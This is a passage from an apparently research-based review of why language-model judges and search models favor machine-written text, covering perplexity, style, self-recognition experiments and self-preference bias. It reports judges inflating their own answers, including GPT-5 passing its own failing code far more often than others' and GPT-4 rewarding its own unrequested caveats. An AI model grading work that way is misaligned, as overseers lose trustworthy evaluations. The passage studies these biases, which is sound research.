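All of these tests compare one model's text with another's, so they can't show whether machine text deserves to be preferred to human text. Researchers usually study that question with human readers. A study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026, suggests that readers may also like machine prose better. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told each reader who wrote the story, but sometimes gave the wrong author.

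Readers rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026). But they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, so the most favorable combination was a ChatGPT story attributed to a person.

Readers are well known to rate writing lower when they think a machine wrote it. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes this effect in 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, and the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports it for stories, whether the true author was a person or an algorithm. A panel that knows who wrote each text therefore measures attitudes to AI along with the quality of the writing, so a human baseline has to be blind. Even hiding the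 label may not be enough. The research assistants in Laurito and colleagues' product experiment saw no labels, but if they recognized GPT-4's style and disliked it, their 36% would understate how good the descriptions were.

Blind readers don't agree on the main question either. Appel, Malecki and colleagues collected 200 stories from ChatGPT and from 100 students and gave them to 380 readers who did not know the source. The readers found both kinds equally entertaining but were less absorbed by ChatGPT's stories, apparently because those used fewer personal pronouns. The Villanova study had four times as many readers but only six stories, so its result may depend on which three ChatGPT happened to produce. For advertising, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) found that people rated AI-generated text above the work of human experts. That is nearly the reverse of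 what the research assistants did with product descriptions.

Human preference therefore varies with the kind of text, the skill of the human writers and the readers on the panel. How much it should count also depends on the task. If a mathematics problem has an answer key, answers should be checked against it rather than put to a panel's vote. For a short story, readers' enjoyment when they don't know who or what wrote it comes close to what quality means, though critics might object. Weisberg suggested that readers preferred the AI stories because they were easier to read and digest, which a literary editor may not count as a merit.

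A shopping assistant is a harder case because it acts for someone. The ideal assistant would still be indifferent between two descriptions that give the same facts about the same item. One argument for using human choices as the standard is that the assistant should choose what its client would have chosen, but good prose can mislead clients too.

### How much of the gap quality can explain

The results for GPT-4's text allow a rough estimate of how much of the models' preference is due to quality. If the machine text had no advantage of any kind, it would be chosen about 50% of the time. In Laurito and colleagues' experiment, models chose the machine version of scientific abstracts 78% of the time, 28 points above an even split, and people chose it 61% of the time, 11 points above. For film summaries, models were 20 points above an even split and people were 8 points above. If people were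 responding to real merit, quality explains about two fifths of the models' preference in both cases, or somewhat more if the human totals include answers of "no preference".

People chose GPT-4's product descriptions less than half the time, while the models chose them 89% of the time, so higher quality explains none of the models' preference for them.

Judge uncertainty explains much of measured self-preference, but it cannot fill this gap in the same way. In the tests with wrong answers, a perfect judge would never pick the inferior text, so guessing looks like bias. In the product test, guessing pulls the result toward an even split, as does a habit of taking the first item, so uncertainty should hide a tilt toward machine text. In Żatuchin's reanalysis, for example, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over the human ones 63% of the time overall, but 83% of the time in the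 pairs it decided by content. Uncertainty could still contribute indirectly if an unsure judge falls back on style.

The judges' remaining defense is that they detect merits that people miss. This is least plausible for products, because the writing models worked only from facts extracted from the human description. They could rearrange those facts and word them better, but couldn't truthfully add any. The defense is more plausible for abstracts, because the writing model was given the whole paper and may have included a result that the researchers left out. Specialists who had also read the papers could check whether the 17-point gap between models and people on abstracts reflects better summaries.

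## Predictable wording and familiar style

One possible reason models favor machine text that people pass over is its predictable wording. A language model can usually predict text from another model more easily than text from a person. If model judges score predictable text higher, machine writers have an advantage over people even when the facts and quality are equal.

### Perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well these predictions fit the text that actually follows. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

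perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, and each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, and the exponential of that average, the perplexity, is about 2.8. On average, the model was roughly as uncertain as if it had to pick among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Now suppose the writer swaps the last word for a less expected one, to which the model gives a probability of 0.05. The average rises to 1.44 and the perplexity to about 4.2, an increase of about 50%. In a text of 400 tokens, the same swap would raise the perplexity by less than half a percent.

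Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text. A contract clause may be easy to predict for a model trained on legal documents and hard for one trained on children's stories. But machine text tends to have low perplexity for many models at once. A model writes by picking tokens it rates as likely, so it rarely produces the odd word choices, slips and sudden turns common in human writing.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B paraphrase 1,000 human-written passages from each of two collections of real search questions, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. They then measured perplexity with GPT-2, an older model that had written none of the text. In Natural Questions, the human passages averaged 36.1, GPT-3.5's versions 24.7 and Llama's 19.4. GPT-2 could predict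 Llama's text most easily, even though Llama comes from Meta and both GPT models come from OpenAI. Text can therefore have low perplexity even when the model measuring it is unrelated to the model that wrote it.

### From predicting text to preferring it

If predictability affects a judge's choices, the connection must come from training, because the judge doesn't calculate a perplexity score before giving its verdict. Text that stays hard to predict after initial training is often bad, full of typing errors, broken sentences or contradictions. When developers then train the model on people's ratings, such text probably loses most comparisons. A model that learns to reproduce those ratings could plausibly rely on predictability as a sign of quality.

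The shortcut would work well enough on human writing, where clean text is usually more predictable than garbled text, but it would fail on machine writing, which is predictable whether or not it is good. A judge that used this shortcut would favor machine text without having learned anything about machines.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that a judge may undervalue text with high perplexity because such text may concern subjects unfamiliar to the judge. They also suggest that training models to imitate dialogues in a preferred style lowers the perplexity of that style. When the judge compares two answers, the one in the preferred style is then easier to predict and closer to what training rewarded.

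This explanation applies even when the judge and the writer are different models. It predicts a broad preference for machine text, like the shared taste Żatuchin found among the five judges in the shopping data. It also predicts a smaller added preference for the judge's own text, because a model's own answers are usually the most predictable to it. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, every judge had a lower average perplexity for its own answers than for other models' answers.

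### Verdicts on chat answers

Wataoka and colleagues tested the idea on Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 exchanges in which a person compared two models' answers to the same request. Eight of the models that had supplied answers now acted as judges. The researchers compared how often each judge agreed with the person in two situations:

bias = P(judge agrees, when the person preferred the judge's answer) − P(judge agrees, when the person preferred the other answer)

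GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other answer. This 52-point difference was the largest among the eight judges, and for three of them the difference was slightly negative. GPT-4's figure is hard to interpret because people preferred its answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. The 278 pairs it lost probably include many close calls and a few careless votes, and even an unbiased judge would disagree with people on some of those.

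To look for a cause, the researchers computed each judge's perplexity for both answers in a pair. They grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity, then calculated how often the judge picked the first answer in each group and how often people did. They could do this only for the six open models because they couldn't get the necessary probabilities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Four of the six favored the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. So did several Llama models that the researchers added later, even though those models had written none of the answers they judged.

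The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not. For all but two weak models, a given difference in perplexity went with about the same verdicts in both groups. They concluded that self-preference may arise only because a judge's own answers are more predictable to it, in which case an equally predictable answer from another model would win as often.

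The evidence is a correlation, and perplexity in this test reflects more than wording. The researchers measured it given the user's request, so it also depends on whether the judge would have given the same answer. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, a model trained on the correct answer will assign "Canberra" a much lower perplexity than "Sydney", and a judge that prefers "Canberra" is right to do so. Comparing the judge with people removes some of this problem, but a judge may have information that the person who voted lacked.

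GPT-4, which had by far the largest bias, is also missing from the perplexity analysis. Wataoka and colleagues looked at individual cases instead and found that GPT-4 and people disagreed mostly about style. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and ended by asking for more context. GPT-3.5 simply listed items such as blue jeans and blueberries. The person and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer. The researchers suspect that an advanced model rewards answers that follow the policies it was trained on. This mechanism differs from predictability, since a judge could reward a caveat even in wording it would never have used.

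Other researchers found related patterns in 2024, which they called "likelihood bias" and "familiarity bias", and a standard explanation of self-preference is now that models prefer text they can easily predict. But later results have made this harder to defend as a complete explanation. If much of the measured self-preference is really uncertainty, as Roytburg and colleagues argue, there is less self-preference for predictability to explain. Some judges in Yang and colleagues' study also marked their own answers down, which should be rare if judges prefer the most predictable text and find their own the most predictable. Those judges may have found their competitors' answers more predictable than their own, but the study didn't measure this. Wording also seems unlikely to make a judge wrong about whether an answer contains a comma, yet Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference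 Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found signs of self-preference even on criteria that a program can check.

### Search models that rank machine text higher

An agent that shops or does research often sees only the documents that a search model returns, so a preference in the search model takes effect before any judge compares two texts. Developers build many search models by retraining a language model such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words. The retrained model turns each query and each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and scores a document by how closely its embedding lines up with the query's.

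Dai and colleagues had found that such search models often rank a machine's rewrite above the human original, although the meaning is much the same, and called this source bias. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) set out to show that low perplexity causes it. They had Llama 2 7B rewrite human documents at different temperatures, using three collections that covered general web search, COVID research and scientific papers. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, so a rewrite at low temperature has more predictable wording.

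Rewrites generated at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, as measured by BERT, and a search model called ANCE gave these more predictable rewrites higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was stronger than −0.8 in all three collections. This is good evidence about the effect of predictability, because a machine wrote every version from the same instruction. Still, rewrites at high temperatures may contain more mistakes or drift further from the original. Human annotators saw few differences in quality, but they made only 20 checks per temperature in each collection.

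The second step used two-stage least squares, a statistical method, because a document's meaning can affect both its perplexity and its relevance. Casual conversation, for example, is more predictable than a research paper and relevant to different queries. The method uses a third variable, called an instrument, that changes perplexity without being tied to meaning. Wang and colleagues used the document's source, human or machine, as the instrument.

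1. Predict each document's perplexity from its source alone.
2. Estimate how the relevance score changes with this predicted perplexity.

Because the source has only two values, the result amounts to a simple ratio:

effect of perplexity = (average machine score − average human score) / (average machine perplexity − average human perplexity)

If the machine versions scored 0.2 higher and had a perplexity 10 points lower, the estimated effect would be −0.02 for each point of perplexity. This calculation attributes the machine versions' entire advantage to perplexity. That is correct only if a document's source affects its score in no other way, which Wang and colleagues assume. The method accounts for differences in meaning, but if the rewriting also makes a document clearer or better organized, the method counts that benefit as an effect of perplexity too.

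The researchers applied it to six search models and three collections. The estimated effect was negative in 16 of the 18 combinations and statistically significant in ten. Support was weakest for scientific papers, where only one search model showed a significant effect. Wang and colleagues call the effects relatively weak, but add that even a small advantage can matter in a ranking, where only the order of the documents counts. They also found that the estimates barely changed with the temperature of the rewrites. That supports their account, since an advantage with another cause would be less likely to vary with perplexity.

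Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why search models might behave this way. Training adjusts a model in the direction that reduces its error. They show that, under certain assumptions, the adjustments that would make a document's words easier to predict point in the same direction as those that would bring the document closer to a relevant query. A model that has learned to match queries with documents therefore also gives higher scores to predictable documents. The proof assumes, among other things, that the embeddings of a query and a relevant document point the same way and that retraining the model preserves its original ability to predict words. It covers BERT-like search models that average over a document's tokens. The researchers leave models that generate text from left to right, like the judges in the other studies, to future work.

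If the account is right, search models learned to favor predictable documents from human writing alone, before machine text became common. This preference had little visible effect until collections filled with machine text, which is unusually predictable. The account also implies that search models that predict text better should rank documents better but also favor machine text more. Five of the six search models fit the expected link between predicting text and ranking well.

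Wang and colleagues also used the estimated effect to correct the scores, multiplying each document's perplexity by the estimate and subtracting the result from its score. Because the estimate is negative, this raises scores most for documents with high perplexity, which are mostly human-written. They estimated the effect from 128 pairs of documents in the web search collection and applied it to every collection. In the table, negative numbers mean the search model favors machine rewrites, and positive numbers mean it favors human originals.

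| Search model | Web search | COVID research | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → +5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → +29.2 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → +35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → +26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → +23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → +1.6 |

The correction usually lowered ranking performance by less than two points, though BERT lost about eight points on COVID research. It moved every search model toward human text, but often by too little or far too much. On scientific papers, three search models that had been nearly neutral ended up strongly preferring human originals. The effect of a point of perplexity evidently varies by subject. The improvement elsewhere doesn't show that perplexity caused the gap, because any correction that mostly raises human documents would narrow it.

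In an appendix, Wang and colleagues discuss whether to correct the scores at all. A ranking that favors rewrites gives authors less reason to write anything original, but users may benefit from the rewrites' better coherence. The researchers suggest that predictability might be a reasonable sign of quality up to some threshold, and that search models should ignore any predictability beyond it.

### Changing the style and keeping the content

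Rewriting experiments measure the influence of style on judges more directly. In *Beyond the Surface*, two models answered the same 500 everyday requests, and then DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both sets of answers in one style, either "attractive" or "humorous". The researchers measured the judge's self-preference before and after the rewriting. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of neutral models used for comparison so that it wouldn't evaluate its own prose.

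| Judge | New style | Self-preference before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (untuned) | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (untuned) | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 | 30% |

The reductions range from 30% to about 60%, wider than the "third to a half" in Żatuchin's summary. The two larger judges had so little self-preference initially that their percentage reductions mean little. For the smaller judges, a good part of the preference depended on style, but some of it remained.

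The part of the preference that survived rewriting may come from content. To check that DeepSeek had kept the content, the researchers compared numerical representations of one model's answers before and after rewriting and found that they largely overlapped. This comparison can show that the topic is the same, but it could miss a dropped caveat or a corrected mistake. The part that disappeared could also have several causes. Rewriting gave both answers DeepSeek's wording, which made them more alike in predictability and polish and weakened any traces that might have let the judge recognize its own text.

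A second experiment in *Beyond the Surface* changed the judges' training instead, using the same 200,000 conversations to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained on their own data showed 6.1 and 7.6 points, respectively. Models trained on the same conversations write more alike and may also judge more alike, which would weaken each model's preference for its own answers. This fits an explanation based on familiar style, but the study didn't measure whether each model's text had become more predictable to the other.

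Chen and colleagues kept the texts the same and changed the question they asked the judges. The judges first rated each passage's general quality from 1 to 5. The table shows these ratings with the passages' perplexity and average length. All the passages contained the correct answer.

| Collection and writer | Perplexity (GPT-2) | Length | GPT-3.5's rating | Llama 2's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
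| Natural Questions, human | 36.1 | 100 | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 24.7 | 114 | 4.13 | 3.91 |
| Natural Questions, Llama 2 | 19.4 | 104 | 4.19 | 3.94 |
| MS MARCO, human | 29.2 | 69 | 3.93 | 3.54 |
| MS MARCO, GPT-3.5 | 24.5 | 71 | 4.06 | 3.86 |
| MS MARCO, Llama 2 | 22.0 | 97 | 4.13 | 3.91 |

Chen and colleagues present the result as self-preference, but GPT-3.5 rated Llama's passages slightly above its own in both collections. Both judges' ratings followed the order of perplexity, with Llama's text first, GPT-3.5's second and the human text last. The perplexity explanation predicts this order, but with only three writers the match could be a coincidence, and Llama may just have been the better paraphraser.

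The judges then rated how suitable each passage was for answering a specific question. GPT-3.5's preference for machine text was no longer significant in either collection. Llama 2's preference weakened in MS MARCO but grew in Natural Questions, from about 0.2 points to about 0.5. Żatuchin's summary that judges show self-preference when asked about style but not when asked about facts therefore holds only for GPT-3.5.

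The contrast was sharper when the researchers put a wrong answer into the judge's own passage. When rating quality, GPT-3.5 scored its own false passages slightly above the true human ones. When rating suitability for the question, it scored the true human passages higher, 3.27 to 3.00 in Natural Questions. On the same test, Llama 2 still scored its own false passages higher, 3.31 to 2.90.

In a final test, the models answered a question from two passages instead of rating them. When both passages were true, neither model relied much more on its own passage than on the human one. When only the human passage was true, Llama 2 followed it 81% of the time in Natural Questions, despite the ratings it had given, and GPT-3.5 did so 70% of the time. The models had made up the false answers on request, so those answers didn't reflect what the models believed. This may be why the models readily set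 them aside, while the readers in Tan and colleagues' study tended to follow passages that repeated their own beliefs.

How much style matters thus depends on the task. A judge given a vague instruction to rate quality can reward familiar prose, whereas a model looking for a date or a place name can use either version. Choosing a product from its description is closer to rating quality, because no single fact determines the choice.

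### Length, formatting and polish

Text with low perplexity usually has other features that judges may like. For example, studies have found that judges prefer longer answers. Perplexity is an average per token, so adding words doesn't necessarily lower it, but a long answer often includes stock phrases and repeats earlier words, which makes its later tokens easy to predict. In Natural Questions, Llama's passages were shorter than GPT-3.5's and still received higher ratings, so length can't explain that difference. In MS MARCO, Llama's passages were much longer, so length and predictability both favor them. Chen and colleagues also tested passages of more than 300 words in the question-answering task and found no consistent preference for them, with rates between 40% and 55.5%. However, that sample had only 100 passages, and the relevant fact takes up a small part of a passage of any length.

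Formatting is harder to separate from predictability. Headings, bullet points and bold type make an answer look organized, and models use them so often that they are also easy for a model to predict. Neither Wataoka and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues varied formatting on its own. Even if a judge preferred the bulleted version of two otherwise identical answers, the preference could come from predictability or from raters having rewarded bullet points during the judge's training.

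Polished writing tends to be predictable, since correcting a spelling mistake nearly always lowers perplexity. But a sentence repeated ten times is highly predictable and very poor writing, and a precise technical term or a fresh comparison can make a sentence both better and less predictable. Judges that reward predictability should therefore prefer a cliché to a well-chosen unusual phrase, while judges that reward polish should not. The temperature experiment with search models comes closest to testing this, but it measured search scores rather than a judge's choice between two texts.

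The remedy also depends on whether agents favor machine text for its polish or its predictability. A person can match the polish by fixing spelling and structure without a model's help, but matching the predictability would mean choosing the words a model would have chosen, which in practice means letting a model rewrite the text.

How directly a passage answers the question also matters. When GPT-3.5 wrote passages from a question and its answer, without paraphrasing a human passage, it relied on these passages 86% of the time in Natural Questions and 75% in MS MARCO. For Llama 2, the figures were 38% and 57%. Such passages state the answer in terms close to the question, which may make them more predictable, but they are also more useful to a reader who wants an answer. The measurements don't show whether GPT-3.5 was responding to the predictability or the usefulness.

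### Ease of reading in people

People also favor what they can take in easily. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman argue in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004) that easy processing feels pleasant and that people attribute the pleasure to the object itself. In an earlier experiment, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed participants statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read on a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true at about chance.

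Alter and Oppenheimer (2006), in *Predicting Short-Term Stock Fluctuations by Using Processing Fluency*, found a similar effect in financial judgments. Participants expected invented companies with easily pronounced names to do better on the stock market than those with awkward names. Real shares with easily pronounced names also did better just after they began trading.

People can correct for the effect when they notice that the ease or difficulty has an irrelevant source. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) found that readers rated a writer as less intelligent when the text was in a hard-to-read font. In another experiment, the text was faint because the printer was low on toner. Readers could see that this had nothing to do with the writer, and they overcorrected, rating the writer as more intelligent.

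None of the experiments on judges and search models described above tests whether a model makes this kind of correction. The closest evidence is from the résumé study, where telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text weakened its preference for machine text. But that instruction concerns authorship and doesn't tell the judge that some texts are easier to predict for an irrelevant reason. Chen and colleagues changed what the judge was supposed to assess, which is different from having it discount a misleading impression.

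A test closer to Oppenheimer's would show a judge two texts with equal content and explain that one is oddly worded because it was badly translated by machine. If the judge usually favored predictable text, the explanation should weaken that preference, and a judge that overcorrected as people did would start to favor the oddly worded text. A weaker preference alone wouldn't prove that the judge had noticed its own reaction, since it might be following a hint about which text to favor.

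The comparison with people has other limits. A reader slows down over a difficult sentence and can feel the effort, while a standard language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, expected or not. Researchers calculate perplexity from the model's probabilities, and nothing in these studies shows that the model has anything like the feeling of ease that people misread. Some things that make reading hard for people, such as faint toner or an awkward font, also don't affect a model that receives text as tokens.

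People find different phrases familiar because they have read and heard different things. Models from different companies learn from much the same public text, so the same wording is likely to be predictable to them. In a market with many buyers, the effects of people's varied habits may partly cancel out. But if a few similar models choose for most of those buyers, a preference for predictable wording would push nearly all the choices in the same direction.

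## Whether models recognize their own writing

A judge might also favor a text because it recognizes the text as its own. This is a narrower claim than a preference for predictable wording. The judge must identify its own writing more often than chance would predict, and its preference must depend on that recognition, so that it would rate the same text lower if it didn't recognize it. There must also be no third factor that causes both the recognition and the preference. For example, a judge that finds its own style easy to predict might, for that reason alone, both rate a text highly and guess that it wrote it, in which case recognition would not explain the high rating.

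*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that models judging text favor their own writing because they recognize it. The paper uses "self" to mean only the same underlying model, so the claim doesn't require a sense of self. A judge usually has no record of having written the text, so it has to infer the author from the words.

### Recognition in news summaries

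Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize 1,000 news articles from each of two collections that came with human-written summaries. They then showed each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. In separate queries, they asked the model which summary it had written and which was better.

When asked to pick its own summary from a pair, GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also scored above 50%. All three did best when the other summary was written by a person. Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so it may only have been telling machine writing from human writing. When the models saw one summary at a time, only GPT-4 showed any real ability to recognize its own, and it rarely identified any summary as its own, even when it was.

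In the paired test, the models also preferred their own summaries. Quality alone can't account for this, because the rates at which two models picked their own text over each other's added up to more than 100%. Suppose one model picks its own summary over the other's for 70% of articles, and the other picks its own for 60%. Then both pick their own for at least 30% of the articles, and in each of those cases at most one of them can have picked the better summary.

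### What training adds to the correlation

To test whether recognizing their own writing causes models to prefer it, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries. Both then exceeded 90% accuracy, and training on one collection of articles carried over to the other. The models' preference for their own text rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize it.

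Changing one model's self-recognition through training gives stronger evidence than a correlation across models that haven't had that training. GPT-4 may recognize its summaries better than Llama 2 does and also write better ones, and any such difference could produce a correlation. When one model is trained, the articles and summaries stay the same, so a rise in its preference for its own summaries must come from something the training did, though not necessarily from better recognition.

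Panickssery and colleagues ruled out the alternative explanation that training had made the models better writers. Judges gave the trained models' new summaries an average preference of only 0.46 over the original model's. The researchers also trained models on unrelated questions, such as which summary was longer or had more vowels. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers take as a sign that training had not distorted the relationship. But the models would also fall on that line if both answers depended on something more general, such as how firmly a model chooses between two texts.

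In both tasks, the model also saw the same kind of prompt, an article and two summaries, and replied "1" or "2". A model trained to reply with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when asked which summary is better. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, trained three newer models to recognize their own text and found that this can also make a model rank its own answers higher in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions. A habit of replying "1" or "2" is less likely to explain that result, because the AlpacaEval judge ranks many models' answers.

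Even if training a model to recognize its own writing strengthens its self-preference, the model may not prefer a particular summary because it recognized it. Panickssery and colleagues measured how closely a model's confidence that it wrote a summary matched its confidence that the summary was better, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For the shorter summaries, training raised the figure from 0.41 to 0.74 in GPT-3.5 but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.58 in Llama 2. The researchers say their experiments support the claim that recognition causes self-preference but don't prove it.

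### Models that claim the best answer

Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, had ten models write "security questions" that would help them recognize their own answers. All ten models then answered the questions without knowing their purpose, and the researchers removed answers that named a model or its developer. Finally, each model had to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

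On some questions, models identified their own answers more than 90% of the time, often because those answers had a giveaway such as an opening compliment or a partial refusal. With answers of up to 100 words, Claude 3 Opus identified its own 82% of the time when the answers opened with such a preamble and 62% of the time when they had no giveaway.

Over all the questions, several models scored well below 50%, so they weren't just guessing. When choosing between their two answers, GPT-3.5 picked its own only about 30% of the time, while Claude 3 Opus picked its own about 88% of the time. The ten models largely agreed on whose answers to claim as their own, and apart from GPT-4 the order resembled a public ranking of ability. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a model picks the answer it considers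 best, regardless of who wrote it.

They suggest that this comes from training on people's ratings. Such training steers a model toward answers people rate highly, so it may treat any such answer as one it would have given. If different developers' raters have similar tastes, the developers' models will too.

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) asked ten newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether they had written each of a set of texts, shown one at a time. Each model had written a tenth of the texts, so a model that always answered no would be right 90% of the time. The models' accuracy averaged 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on texts of about 500 words.

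A model that correctly judged 80% of its own texts and 80% of other models' texts would score below 90% but still have a real ability to recognize its own writing. But the individual answers show little sign of such an ability. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never identified a text as their own, while GLM-4.5 identified nearly half of them as its own, mostly wrongly.

When the models had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right 10% to 11% of the time, about the same as chance. At least 94% of their answers named GPT or Claude models, which had written 40% of the texts. Their written reasoning often associated good writing with those two families. In one case, GPT-5 ruled itself out, reasoning that OpenAI hadn't released it yet.

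### Why the tests disagree

Panickssery and colleagues showed models pairs of short news summaries, in which the other summary could be by a human. Davidson and colleagues used open-ended questions and compared models only with other models. Bai and colleagues had models judge one text at a time. St. Amand and colleagues varied such features of the test systematically, with up to 21 models and 250 prompts. Models recognized their own writing more accurately when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and when the text appeared inside the user's message rather than as one of their own earlier replies. Accuracy also varied with the task, for example between writing code and summarizing.

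St. Amand and colleagues also found that models tend to claim good text as their own. They measured each model's strength by its rating on Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers. Models identified their own text almost perfectly when the other writer was a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it was a stronger one. In paired comparisons, how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how often it claimed that text, depending on the task.

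In the main paired format, 21 of 23 judges picked out their own text more than half the time, even against a writer with the same rating. This could be recognition beyond quality, but it could also be preference, because equal ratings mean only that people like the two models equally. A judge that rates its own text slightly higher than people do, and picks whichever text it rates higher as its own, will score above 50% without recognizing anything.

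*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about each next token as they read responses to 20 prompts. Each of five models was less uncertain on its own text than on any other model's. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters. In models with about 70 billion, it was 0.1 to 0.4 units on a logarithmic scale, roughly equivalent to cutting the number of likely next tokens by 10% to 33%. A model acting as a judge could use this difference to recognize its own text, but the measurement doesn't show that any judge does. Lower uncertainty could also make the text more appealing to the judge without any recognition.

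*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model might also recognize its own writing by checking whether a text agrees with its earlier internal state. That could work within one conversation, but a model judging the text in a new conversation has no such state and would have to compare the text with what it would have written.

### Length, predictability and recognition on the same data

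Pombal and colleagues compared recognition with other explanations of self-preference in a study where judges marked answers against checklists. They counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge makes this error twice as often on its own answers.

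When GPT-5 judged computer code, it wrongly passed its own programs on 38% of the tests they had failed, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by other developers' models, a ratio of about 20. GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to catch, but the ratio was still about 7 when the researchers used only tests that both GPT-5 and OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-120B had failed. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 recognized its own code, because it may have misread the problem the same way when writing the code and when judging it.

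The researchers grouped the answers by how predictable each was to each of nine open-weight judges. They separately asked each judge whether it had written each answer. The table shows the ratios for the most predictable quarter of answers and for the judges' own answers, split by whether the judge identified them as its own.

| Task | Most predictable quarter | Judge claimed its answer | Judge did not claim it |
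|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Health advice | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Checkable instructions | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If predictability (measured by perplexity) fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among answers that are about equally predictable. In the most predictable quarter of answers, the ratio for code was 1.48, so predictability doesn't seem to be enough. However, the margin of error is wide (1.10 to 2.61), and a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable within that quarter. The ratio was only 3% above 1 for health advice and no higher than 1 for checkable instructions. The less predictable quarters contained too few of the judges' own answers to be informative.

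Recognition made a clear difference only on code. Judges excused their own failures nearly twice as often as other models' when they said the program was theirs, and less often than other models' when they didn't. On health advice, judges didn't favor their own answers when they claimed them, but they were stricter with their own answers when they didn't. On checkable instructions, claiming an answer made no detectable difference to how often judges excused their own failures relative to other models'.

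Across all twelve judges, the ratio on code also rose with length, from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own programs to 5.32 for the longest, perhaps because long programs are harder to check. Pombal and colleagues examined each property separately, so it is unclear from their data whether recognition would still matter among programs of equal length and predictability.

### Whether "mine" is a cause or a sign of liking

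The results on code fit two opposite explanations. A judge may pass a faulty program because it recognizes the program as its own, or it may claim the program as its own because it rates the program correct. Asking the judge who wrote the program can't settle this, because programs it claims would score higher under either explanation.

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) altered models' answers to make them harder for the models to recognize. Five models acted as judges, comparing answers to multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each answer consisted of a choice and an explanation. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, recognizing the answer correlated with preferring it (0.63). After the researchers replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, judges recognized and preferred their wrong answers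 less often. The same swaps had less effect on judges that had written neither answer, and human raters found the altered answers just as good, so lower quality is unlikely to explain the change.

But the swaps also make the answer less predictable, especially to the model that wrote it. Mahbub and Feng chose the method partly because programs that detect AI text rely on this effect. A judge that merely favors predictable wording would therefore respond in the same way.

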